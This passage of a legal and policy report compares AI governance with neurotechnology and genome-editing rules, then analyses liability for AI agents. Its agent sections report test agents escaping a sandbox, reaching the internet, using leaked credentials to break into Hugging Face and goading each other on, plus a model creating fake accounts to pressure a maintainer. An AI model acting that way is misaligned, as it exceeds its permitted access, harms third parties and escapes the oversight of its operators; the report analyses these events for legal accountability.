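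Software has no equivalent of the licensed clinicians, hospitals and ethics committees that oversee genome editing in patients. Programmers do not need a license, and a company can change a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people in a day. The nearest thing to a clinic is the data center where a developer trains a frontier model, since few companies can afford one. A regulator could inspect a model there before release. But if the developer then publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can run and alter a copy without approval from a hospital or ethics committee.

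AI also develops and spreads faster than genome editing. Casgevy reached patients 11 years after CRISPR appeared, and regulators had years of trial data to study. ChatGPT was in mass use within months of its release, before any regulator had examined it. A summit every three years might keep up with embryo research, but AI developers would replace their models several times between meetings.

Governments also agreed about heritable editing because it is a single act that few people wanted to perform and little money depended on. Few uses of AI are like that. Generating sexual images of people without their consent, which the EU has banned, comes close because it is a specific wrong that hardly anyone defends. Hiring software and medical chatbots have many satisfied customers, so a general ban on either would meet far more resistance.

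AI is easier to govern than genome editing in one respect, because many failures of AI systems show up within days or weeks of release. A regulator that receives incident reports can therefore learn quickly and revise its rules while the product is still on sale. Doctors may have to follow an edited child for decades, and then that child's children, to learn whether the edit did harm.

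## Lessons from the governance of neurotechnology

Surgeons can implant electrodes in the brain to ease the tremors of Parkinson's disease, and some paralyzed patients control computers with their brain signals. Consumers can buy headbands that track their sleep or concentration using electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up the brain's electrical activity through the scalp.

Governments have regulated neurotechnology through both separate rules and general law. Two international organizations wrote recommendations specific to neurotechnology, several American states added brain data to existing privacy laws, and Chile amended its constitution. An employer who wanted staff to wear headbands that track concentration would face quite different rules under each of these measures.

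### The OECD and UNESCO recommendations

The OECD adopted its neurotechnology recommendation in December 2019, seven months after its AI recommendation. Under one of the nine neurotechnology principles, governments should protect "personal brain data," including against discriminatory use in employment and insurance, but each country decides how.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, then wrote a longer text for its 194 member states. Feinholz (2026) reports in *UNESCO Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* that a group of 24 experts from all regions first met in April 2024. UNESCO consulted governments and the public that summer, and specialists from 80 countries negotiated the text in May 2025. The French scientist Hervé Chneiweiss and the American professor Nita Farahany chaired the expert group, which drew on more than 8,000 contributions,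 according to Infomediu's *Ethics of neurotechnology*. Member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025.

A guide published by UNESCO's national commissions recommends that governments require explicit opt-in, or another legal basis, before anyone collects or shares neural data, except in life-threatening emergencies. Employers should consult workers and decide jointly with them before introducing neurotechnology. Each worker should then be free to opt in, and to opt out at any time. Under the guide, children may use the technology for treatment or other well-justified purposes, such as helping a student with learning difficulties, but not to boost the performance of a healthy child.

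This gives a much clearer answer on the headband than principles meant for every technology could. The employer may offer the headband but not require it. But a worker who hopes for promotion may not feel free to refuse, and Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026) warns that such power imbalances can undermine consent.

The Recommendation is also not legally binding. UN News (2025) describes it as guidance that can form the basis of national policies, so a worker could not sue under it. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* suggests that regulators might cite the Recommendation when they enforce existing privacy law, or that legislators might build on it. The article gives UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI as a precedent, saying it partly inspired the EU's AI Act. That is weak evidence, since the European Commission proposed the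 Act in April 2021 and UNESCO adopted its recommendation that November.

UNESCO's AI recommendation already mentioned AI-powered neurotechnology, so member states could have extended it. They wrote a separate text on neurotechnology instead, but UNESCO reused much of the first. According to Feinholz, who was acting head of the UNESCO division responsible for ethics, the two have a similar structure. UNESCO also plans to help governments apply the new text with readiness assessments and ethical impact assessments, as it does for AI. UNESCO has therefore shared staff and methods across technologies while keeping separate rules for each.

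### From brain signals to mental states

The two texts soon overlapped. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2024) lists sensors that are not neurotechnology but raise similar problems when used to infer mental states, including eye trackers, voice analysis, typing patterns, heart rate monitors and systems that recognize emotions in faces. The final text also covers "non-neural data" that allows such inferences. The mandate of WHO's committee on genome editing limited it to one technique, whereas UNESCO's drafters also addressed similar harms from outside their own field.

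If a government regulated only devices that measure the brain, an employer could replace a headband that measures concentration with software that estimates it from workers' faces, using the webcams they already have. The workers would lose the same privacy. AI makes this substitution practical because it can find patterns in weak signals that nobody could interpret by hand.

The World Economic Forum (2025) argues that regulators should protect people from harmful inferences about their mental states, whatever the source of the data. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove reaches a similar conclusion in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026). He considers protection for neural data necessary but far from sufficient, because companies can learn so much about the mind from other data.

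Rules about inferences are hard to write. People infer each other's moods all day, and a music app does something similar when it suggests calm songs at night, so a workable rule would have to specify which inferences it prohibits, by whom, and for what decisions. It would also be harder to enforce than a rule about devices, since an inspector can see a headband but not a calculation on a company's server.

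The AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, but only when the inferences come from biometric data. The ban would not cover software that guessed a worker's mood from the wording of emails.

Rules about inferences don't cover devices that change the brain. An EEG headband that also stimulates its wearer's brain could cause harm without collecting any data. Governments still need device rules for brain stimulation, though rules about inferences are better suited to mind reading.

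### Adding neural data to American privacy laws

Colorado's brain-data law began when Sean Pauzauskie, a neurologist, suggested it to his state legislator, Cathy Kipp, at a meeting in Fort Collins. He told The Colorado Sun (2025) that she replied, "Who would be against people owning their own brain data?" The brain-data bills in Colorado, California and Montana passed unanimously or nearly so.

In 2024, Colorado and California amended their general consumer privacy laws to cover neural data. Legislators had to write little more than a definition, since the regulators, penalties and rules on sensitive data already existed. But each law's existing exclusions also apply to neural data.

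Colorado requires companies to get consent to use "biological data," which includes neural data, but the law covers such data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify people. Headband makers generally measure attention or sleep, so Victory (2025), in *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem*, doubts that the law covers many consumer uses, if any. The law also excludes employees from its definition of a consumer, according to Arnold & Porter's *Neural Data Privacy Regulation* (2025), so an employer that uses headbands to monitor its workers falls outside it on both grounds.

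California's privacy law protects employees but gives them only a limited right to opt out of some uses of their neural data. It also excludes anything a company infers from "nonneural information," so it would not cover the webcam software.

Montana amended its genetic privacy law in 2025 but kept the old definition of the companies it covers, those that sell genetic tests or handle genetic data. A headband maker that does neither may be exempt. Victory suspects that legislators kept the definition by accident. Connecticut's amendment covers only data from the brain and spinal cord, although Victory points out that pupils, breathing and heart rate could reveal much the same information.

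Legislators chose some of these limits deliberately. Victory explains that carve-outs like California's for inferred data were meant to keep the laws workable. But Colorado's exclusion of employees came from an older law about shoppers, and Montana's definition of the companies it covers came from one about DNA tests. Legislators who add AI to an old statute could inherit gaps in the same way. They can reduce the risk by testing the amended law on a few realistic cases before they vote.

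Four states' new neural data privacy laws use technology-specific definitions but leave general privacy regulators in charge. They are therefore more of a mixture than the decisive shift away from "tech-agnostic" privacy statutes that Mathews (2025) sees in *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States*.

State legislators have since proposed tougher rules. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) counted nine bills in the first six weeks of 2026. One Illinois bill would bar employers from requiring neurotechnology or using its data in decisions about staff. It would let people sue for at least $2,500 over a negligent violation and $15,000 over an intentional one.

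Legislatures can narrow proposals before passing them, however. Vermont's bill originally set privacy standards for neural data and banned devices from bypassing people's conscious decisions without their consent. According to Downs Rachlin Martin's *Data Privacy, Technology and AI*, the version that passed is a statement of neurological rights that also provides for further study of AI in health care and other fields.

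California went furthest on the workplace. On 30 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law restricting AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects data from the nervous system, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Employment Practices Solutions' *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026) describes the law as a ban with exemptions for some industries. Unlike the state's privacy law, it would probably stop both the headband and the webcam software. But because the ban covers AI-powered tools, an employer might argue that it doesn't apply to a headband that uses a simple formula.

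Congress has not enacted a neural data law, though members have introduced bills. Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) notes that federal health privacy law doesn't cover most consumer devices, because companies collect the data outside medical settings. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive uses, but only case by case.

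### Chile's constitutional right

Chile amended its constitution in October 2021 to require special protection for brain activity and "the information derived from it." Guido Girardi, a senator who had helped start the reform, later used an Insight headset made by the American company Emotiv and went to court over the data it had collected. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Emotiv had violated his privacy and mental integrity by storing and commercializing his brain data, and ordered the company to delete it.

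This is the clearest result any neurotechnology rule has produced. A citizen obtained a binding order against a foreign company less than two years after the amendment. The order was also easy to carry out, since a company can delete a person's recordings far more easily than it can remove the person's influence from a trained AI model.

Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* explains that the court did not settle how the law should treat the performance scores that Emotiv's software derives from brain signals. The court told Chile's public health authority to ensure the headset complied with the law. In 2024 the authority concluded that the headset was not a medical device, because Emotiv marketed it for research and personal use instead of diagnosis or treatment. The headset therefore fell outside the authority's ordinary powers, much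 as a general chatbot usually falls outside the FDA's.

A bill that would supply detailed rules has passed Chile's Senate, but the lower house was still considering it in April 2026. Until it passes, Chileans have a strong right but no obvious regulator to enforce it before someone sues.

The ruling is also weaker evidence for special rights than it first appears. Some commentators think ordinary privacy and data protection law could have produced much the same order. Stanford Law School replies that only the amendment gives information derived from brain activity a constitutional status. That status could matter in a future dispute over scores, but it didn't decide this case.

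| Instrument | What it covers | Who can enforce it | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD recommendation (2019) | Responsible innovation in neurotechnology, including brain data | Nobody; the OECD reviews what governments do | Principles for national policy |
| UNESCO recommendation (2025) | Neurotechnology, and any data that can reveal mental states | Nobody; governments decide how to apply it | In force for a year |
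| Colorado privacy law (amended 2024) | Neural data that companies use to identify consumers | Attorney general and district attorneys | No known ruling on neural data |
| California privacy law (amended 2024) | Neural data, but not inferences from other data | Attorney general and state privacy agency | No known ruling on neural data |
| Chile's constitution (amended 2021) | Brain activity and information derived from it | Individuals, through the courts | One deletion order; detailed law still pending |

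The text with the widest scope is not legally binding, while the enforceable American privacy laws have narrow definitions. This is unsurprising, because governments agree to broad wording more readily when nobody can sue over it. Chile is the exception because its broad wording is enforceable, and its courts now have to work out what that wording means.

### Is brain data different?

Lawyers and ethicists had a similar argument about genetic data in the 1990s. Supporters of special laws said that DNA predicts future illness, reveals facts about relatives and stays the same for life. Critics called this "genetic exceptionalism" and answered that a family's medical history reveals much the same information.

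In 2008, the US Congress sided with supporters of special rules for genetic information and barred health insurers and employers from using it against people. Critics of such rules had a point that the law protected only one of two customers who faced the same unfairness. In most states, an insurer could still charge an individual customer more for having high cholesterol, but not for having a gene that made high cholesterol likely.

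Special treatment therefore requires a morally relevant difference that matches the protection. *Integrating Mental Privacy within Data Protection Laws* (2024) contends that neural information meets this test, and that legislatures should write rules for it as they did for genetic information. Defenders of this view usually argue that brain data is the most direct evidence of mental states, that people can't choose how their brains respond the way they choose what to say or type, and that someone who hands over a recording today can't know what better software will extract from it later.

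Victory is skeptical of the first claim. No device reads minds, and current ones only give clues about what a person may be thinking or feeling, as a heart monitor or browsing history can. He warns of "neuroessentialism," the idea that the nervous system is separate from other sources of information about a person. A record of someone's searches for a divorce lawyer probably reveals more about them than any brain-sensing headband on sale.

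The argument about control is stronger, but it applies to more than the brain. People can't control when their pupils widen or their hearts speed up either. If lack of control is what matters, the law should protect all these signals, as UNESCO recommends, and Montana was wrong to exclude pupil dilation and breathing rate. The worry about future software is also reasonable, but it applies equally to stored DNA and voice recordings.

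Even when a technology really is different, legislators may not need to write new rules for it. *Neural Data and Mental Privacy* argues that neural data has unique features that create new risks, but treats this as only the first step. The next is to ask whether existing rules can handle those risks, and Girardi's case suggests that they can handle at least some.

### The same test for AI

This test is harder to apply to AI because AI is more a capability than a kind of data. People who want special rules for brain data argue that some records are more sensitive than others, while people who want special rules for AI have to argue that an act becomes worse, or needs different controls, when AI performs it.

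Many wrongs are no worse when they involve AI. For example, rejecting an applicant for being 55 is equally unfair whether a clerk or software does it. Scale and opacity may justify extra duties for the employer or its software supplier, but other software can also be opaque and operate at scale, so those duties need not be specific to AI.

AI makes a bigger moral difference when it gives people a new power. A record of someone's heart rate was fairly harmless until software could use it to guess whether that person was depressed. This ability makes ordinary data sensitive, which is a better reason for new law than the use of AI alone.

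The new law may still not need to mention AI. In 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using lie detectors on workers and job applicants. The statute covers polygraphs, voice stress analyzers and similar devices used to judge honesty, so its scope depends largely on what the employer is trying to find out. A court might well apply it to AI that looks for lies in a video interview, though it would first have to decide whether software is a "similar device." Applicants would also have to discover that the software was running. They would notice a polygraph but may not notice a program analyzing their interview, so the old ban would work better with a new duty to tell them.

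## Whether general law can handle AI agents

The American ban on lie detectors works because somebody decides to run the test. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, can do things that nobody decided on. Suppose the owner of a small firm tells an agent to find a cheaper supplier. The agent visits a dozen websites, finds a password somebody left online, and uses it to read a competitor's price list. The owner didn't ask for that, the company that sold the agent has never heard of the competitor, and the developer of the underlying model has never heard of either firm.

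Courts are used to dealing with accidents and with people who act through others. But many laws depend on what a person knew or intended, and when an AI agent causes harm during a routine task, the person closest to the act intended only the task. The task also runs through many companies' systems, so each victim sees only part of it. Responsibility is spread across the developer that trained the model, the deployer that gave the agent its tools and permissions, and the user who gave the instruction.

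### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could attack software. The test environment had no direct internet access, and OpenAI ran the models with weaker safeguards than its public products have. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released, also took part.

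OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck found ways to reach the internet and message each other, then looked for the answers elsewhere. They used login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and from there got into Hugging Face's servers. Most of them gained nothing by it, because they already had the answer that OpenAI's grading checked for.

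Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were involved. It reported that the agents had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models. It had also reported the incident to law enforcement. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company announced its involvement two days later. OpenAI (2026) later said that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

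OpenAI describes the agents' conduct as dangerous actions "that no human directed," but people at OpenAI had warnings. In late May, one team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, and the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp what that meant. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but did not run it on this test. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

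### Computer-misuse law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American hacking statute, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and take information from it, and lets some victims sue. Above the Law, a legal news site, calls the statute "infamously broad." A person who knowingly did what the agents did would be committing a crime, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), but the question is more complex when the actor is an agent.

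Prosecutors could charge OpenAI or its staff, but not the agents, which aren't legal persons. An American company is criminally liable for what its employees do in the course of their work, so prosecutors would have to show that an employee intended the access to Hugging Face. By OpenAI's account, no employee did, because its staff wanted the models to attack practice targets. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized." That would be damning in a human hacker's notes, but here it doesn't prove that OpenAI or anyone on its staff intended the access.

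Courts have dealt with runaway software before. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and spread much further than he expected. He argued that he had not meant to do damage. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the statute required intent only to gain access, not to cause damage, and he had meant his program to enter other people's computers. OpenAI says its staff did not intend such access.

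Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That would not rule out liability under the CFAA, which also punishes people who break in out of curiosity. Prosecutors might do better by showing that staff knew the agents were getting out and restarted the test anyway. But the statute requires intentional access, and knowing about a risk is usually recklessness. The same problem arises with Anthropic. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that its models gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during similar tests.

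Another case concerns who "accesses" a website when an AI agent acts for a user. Perplexity, an AI search company, offers an agent that shops on Amazon for its users. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law journal's online publication, reports that a federal district court barred Perplexity from doing so in March 2026. An appeals court has since lifted the order on the ground that the users, not the company, had accessed Amazon, according to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the ruling rests on the facts of that case.

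Together, this reasoning and the intent rule could leave a victim with nobody to sue. In the supplier example, the firm's owner would have accessed the competitor's system without intending to, and the agent's developer would not have accessed it at all. The reasoning gives OpenAI less protection over Hugging Face, because OpenAI was using its own agents.

California's computer crime law is wider, covering anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone or something else to access it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI under this law on 29 September. LASST's main argument is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

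LASST also relies on an AI-specific rule that California adopted for civil cases. Since January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. It therefore alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

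### Negligence and product liability

Negligence does not require intent. Hugging Face, or the owner of one of the other accounts, would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and caused a loss as a result. Much of the evidence is in OpenAI's own report. OpenAI concedes there that it should have responded sooner to some early signals, and that in a later test the model was over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with OpenAI's normal product instructions and software.

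OpenAI could answer that the agents got out through unknown flaws in another company's software. That defense is reasonable for an ordinary firm but weaker for one that was testing whether its models could find such flaws. OpenAI could also point to the exposed credentials and to weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems, which might reduce the damages.

The amount of money at stake is a bigger obstacle. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, and Hugging Face has mostly described repair work, outside specialists and some exposed data. A private lawsuit also requires a victim who wants to sue, and Hugging Face has chosen to work with OpenAI on the investigation. A startup may prefer to keep a good relationship with the largest company in its industry.

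Product liability fits worse because it applies to products a company supplies to others, and the main model never left OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, but an internal test is not a release in the sense product liability requires. Only individuals can claim under the EU's new directive, so it would not help Hugging Face, but it could help someone if a shopping or filing agent deleted their family photographs.

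The Hugging Face case is unusually simple because one company was developer, deployer and user. In the supplier example, a court would have to decide whether the model's developer trained it to be too persistent, the agent's seller gave it too much freedom, or the owner gave a careless instruction. Each would blame the others, and the evidence would be spread across three companies' logs. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic warns liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question.

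### Consumer protection and public nuisance

State attorneys general have moved faster than private victims. Alabama opened an investigation under its consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier, served a subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). Senator Josh Hawley called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" and opened his own inquiry (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

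California has gone furthest. It subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and sued on 16 November. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two main claims. One is that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by falsely assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control. The other is that its testing is a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that interferes with rights everyone shares, such as the right to safe roads or clean water.

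Neither claim requires the state to prove that someone at OpenAI intended the break-in. For the first, the state can show that OpenAI's promises did not match its practice. For the second, it has to show that the testing was a substantial and unreasonable danger to the public and that OpenAI was responsible. California courts have accepted the second kind of claim before, against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. The complaint therefore stresses what OpenAI knew. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

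California wants a court to change how OpenAI works and take away its profits from risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also seeks $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Those penalties would be trivial for OpenAI unless the court counts hundreds of thousands of violations, so the requested order to change its practices matters more.

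OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major lab has identified. This is a poor defense in court but a fair criticism of regulating AI through lawsuits. If California wins, a judge in San Francisco will write testing rules for OpenAI alone, and Anthropic, which had a similar incident, won't have to follow them. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from unsafe experiments, which supports a rule that binds every developer.

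### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the only law in this group written for AI. The Commission's AI Office enforces its testing, security and incident-reporting duties for models with systemic risk. Hugging Face can't sue for damages under the Act, but the AI Office can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover if it shows that the developer broke a duty intentionally or negligently. The office doesn't have to show that anyone intended the hack.

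The Office first has to show that the Act applies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that in October the Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The difficulty is that the Act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the EU market, and OpenAI's most dangerous model was never for sale. GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the incident gives the Office a stronger case.

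It is also unclear which incidents AI companies must report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that the Act may not cover the next one. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that OpenAI filed no formal report on a related incident, and that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

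The AI-specific law has a gap too. Like product liability, it assumes that danger begins when a company releases something, but agents can do harm while their developer is still testing them.

### A test run by a public body

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), a report by the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), describes a July 2026 test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The Institute had left internet access on and cyber safeguards off. It says no harm resulted.

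Here the developer and the deployer were different organizations, and the deployer was part of the government. Britain's Computer Misuse Act, like the CFAA, generally requires that a person knew the access was unauthorized, and nobody at the Institute seems to have meant the model to attack a real project. The maintainer could sue the government for negligence, but would have no claim without a loss. Consumer protection law, California's best tool against OpenAI, is aimed at businesses dealing with customers. Parliament and the press can ask questions, and the Institute did publish its findings.

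When the Institute replayed the scenario, it also found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. A deployer who only instructs an agent to behave has therefore probably not taken reasonable care. It also needs to limit what the agent can reach. A court could use this finding in later negligence cases involving any deployer.

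### Agency, strict liability and legal identity

Some proposals would borrow the rule that an employer is liable for harm workers cause in the course of their jobs, even if it forbade the conduct. Under that rule, OpenAI would be liable for what the agents did because they were trying, in a perverse way, to finish the test it had set them. But American agency law treats software as a tool, because a legal agent must be a person. Legislators could extend the rule to software without calling it an employee.

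Strict liability would go further and make a company pay without proof of carelessness. Courts already apply it to people who keep tigers or use explosives. Lopez (2026) reports in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act, which would hold companies liable when their agents hack into other people's systems. This would deal directly with the problem of missing intent in civil cases.

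Such a rule may not need to mention AI. A law could make anyone who runs software pay when that software breaks into someone else's computer, whether it is an agent or a badly written script. That law would have covered Morris's program. But it would also catch a hobbyist whose computer was taken over by a criminal, so it would need an exception for people who lost control because of someone else's crime.

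A more radical idea is to give agents their own legal status. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on reform, raised legal personality in a 2025 discussion paper as a possible answer to "liability gaps," where no person is liable for harm an AI causes. Alexander and colleagues distinguish two versions. An AI could be a fictional person, as a company is, with rights and duties that the law can grant and withdraw. Or it could have a legal identity closer to a human's, with some rights that nobody can remove. They tentatively prefer legal identity for some advanced future systems, but not for today's.

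Neither version would have helped Hugging Face. If the agent had had legal personality, OpenAI could have argued that Hugging Face should sue the agent, which would have owned nothing unless the law made its developer fund it. Companies have limited liability partly because they hold assets that creditors can claim, and an agent that exists for a few hours of testing has no such assets.

Lopez, who founded the AI Rights Institute, thinks liability works when an agent has a known owner, but he worries about agents without one. He imagines an agent that earns its own money, rents a server and copies itself there. Nobody has documented such a system. If one appeared, victims could still take legal action against the company that rented out the server or whoever launched the agent, though they might not be able to find the person who launched it.

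Technical identification is a more useful kind of identity for now. The Linux Foundation launched the Agent Name Service project on 10 November, which Lopez compares to the system that lets people check who is behind a website. A car's number plate leads the police to its owner, even though the car is not a legal person. An agent trying to avoid detection might not identify itself, so services would have to refuse unidentified agents.

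### Guidance for agents

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is voluntary guidance written specifically for agents, and it leaves existing law in place. It advises companies to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, decide which steps need a person's approval, test and monitor the agent, and make sure users understand it. Early in 2026, the US standards agency NIST asked how far existing standards for identifying software and controlling its access could also cover agents.

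Much of Singapore's advice would also suit a new employee with a company password, so it makes sense to start by extending existing rules. But agents also fail in ways that employees seldom do. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on real systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as permission and continued. Existing access controls check whether a program has the right credentials but not whether its instructions came from someone entitled to give them, so this is a good subject for guidance written for agents.

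Guidance alone would not have been enough at OpenAI, which already had safeguards but did not apply them to the test. The main legal value of guidance may be as evidence of carelessness, as Wallach and Marchant suggested for industry standards.

### Which gaps are matters of proof

| Problem | Proof or law | What would address it |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing an act to a particular agent, deployer and user | Proof | Duties to keep logs; identification of agents |
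| Showing that a developer was careless | Proof | Agreed testing standards; powers to obtain internal records |
| No person intended the access | Law | Civil liability for break-ins by software a company runs |
| The user "accessed" a system and the developer did not | Law | A rule on who answers for an agent's access |
| Harm from a model that its developer never released | Law, under product liability and perhaps the AI Act | Duties that begin with testing |
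| A dangerous act that causes no loss | Law | Compulsory reporting of near misses |

The problems of proof are serious but familiar. California's complaint says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. A court can order a company to produce more, as it could in a case about a chemical leak. Agents add speed and volume, but they also help investigators handle both. Hugging Face used AI to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it says would usually take days. An agent's actions may leave a fuller record than a careless employee's, if someone has a duty to keep that record and hand it over.

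Missing intent is a different problem, because better evidence would only confirm that the intent was absent. Legislators should be slow to fill that gap with criminal law. The intent requirement protects people from prison for things they did not mean to do, and it works just as well when the accident involves an agent. A person who sends an agent to break into a rival's systems already has the intent the statute requires. For everyone else, the main question is who pays for the harm, and a civil rule can settle that without determining what any person or agent intended.

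## Whether general law can handle dual-use capabilities

A dual-use capability is one that can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. For example, a model that can explain how viruses evade the immune system can help vaccine researchers, but it might also help someone who wants to cause an epidemic. General law already punishes people who misuse such a capability, but it is less clear that the law requires anyone to check for it before a company releases the model.

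### Banning weapons by their purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 are probably the best examples of technology-neutral law keeping up with new technology. The biological convention bans biological agents and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production," in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The chemical convention bans toxic chemicals unless they are for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine. Lawyers call this focus on purpose the "general purpose criterion." A water company can keep tons of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but an army that fills shells with the same chlorine is making chemical weapons.

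In 1948, before either treaty existed, a UN commission had already defined weapons of mass destruction to include "any weapons developed in the future" with comparable destructive effects, according to the United Nations. In *The INTENT Framework*, Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025) call the biological treaty's definition "future-proof" because it also covers agents that nobody has made yet.

The attackers who poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England in 2018 used a Novichok nerve agent. Novichok agents were not on the chemical weapons treaty's lists, but the treaty's ban covered them anyway. Member states added them to the lists the following year because the lists largely determine which chemicals governments must declare and which sites inspectors routinely visit. The treaty therefore combines a general ban with specific lists for checking compliance, and governments can revise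 the lists without changing the ban. AI law could similarly pair a general ban on misuse with a list of abilities that developers must test for.

The biological weapons treaty has a ban but no inspectors, and talks on an inspection system collapsed in 2001. Both treaties also bind governments, which then have to write their own criminal laws. Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (1998) published a draft convention that would have used the treaties' definitions to make individuals criminally responsible under international law, but governments have not adopted it.

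American law makes it a crime to develop a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to knowingly help a foreign state or an organization do so. Someone who did this with a chatbot's help would be guilty, but the chatbot's developer would be guilty only if it knew, and the statute doesn't require it to find out. The general purpose criterion also does little to restrict the model itself, because a developer with millions of ordinary customers can easily show a peaceful purpose.

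### Export controls and "intrusion software"

Export law avoids the problem of proving intent by making companies ask permission first. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of sensitive goods, software and technology, with a technical description of each. A company may need a license to export a listed item, depending on the destination, the buyer and the use. Catch-all rules cover some unlisted items if the exporter knows that they are meant for a weapons program. These rules don't go out of date as quickly as the list, but they are less clear and depend on what the exporter knows.

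Listing a technique can also restrict people the rule wasn't aimed at. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that agree on common export lists, wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. Its members added to the lists systems for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software," which they defined roughly as software that gets past a computer's defenses and then takes data or changes how programs run.

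Security researchers write code like this to prove that a flaw exists, and they often send it abroad to the company that has to fix it. When the Commerce Department proposed its version of the control in 2015, researchers and technology companies objected that they might need a license to report a flaw, and the department did not adopt that version. Wassenaar members added exceptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks in 2017, and the United States adopted the revised control in 2021, eight years after the original decision.

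The drafters had described something that attackers and defenders both do. The exceptions worked by taking purpose into account, much as the weapons treaties do. A rule that describes only an AI model's ability to find flaws in software will likewise restrict the people who repair software along with those who attack it.

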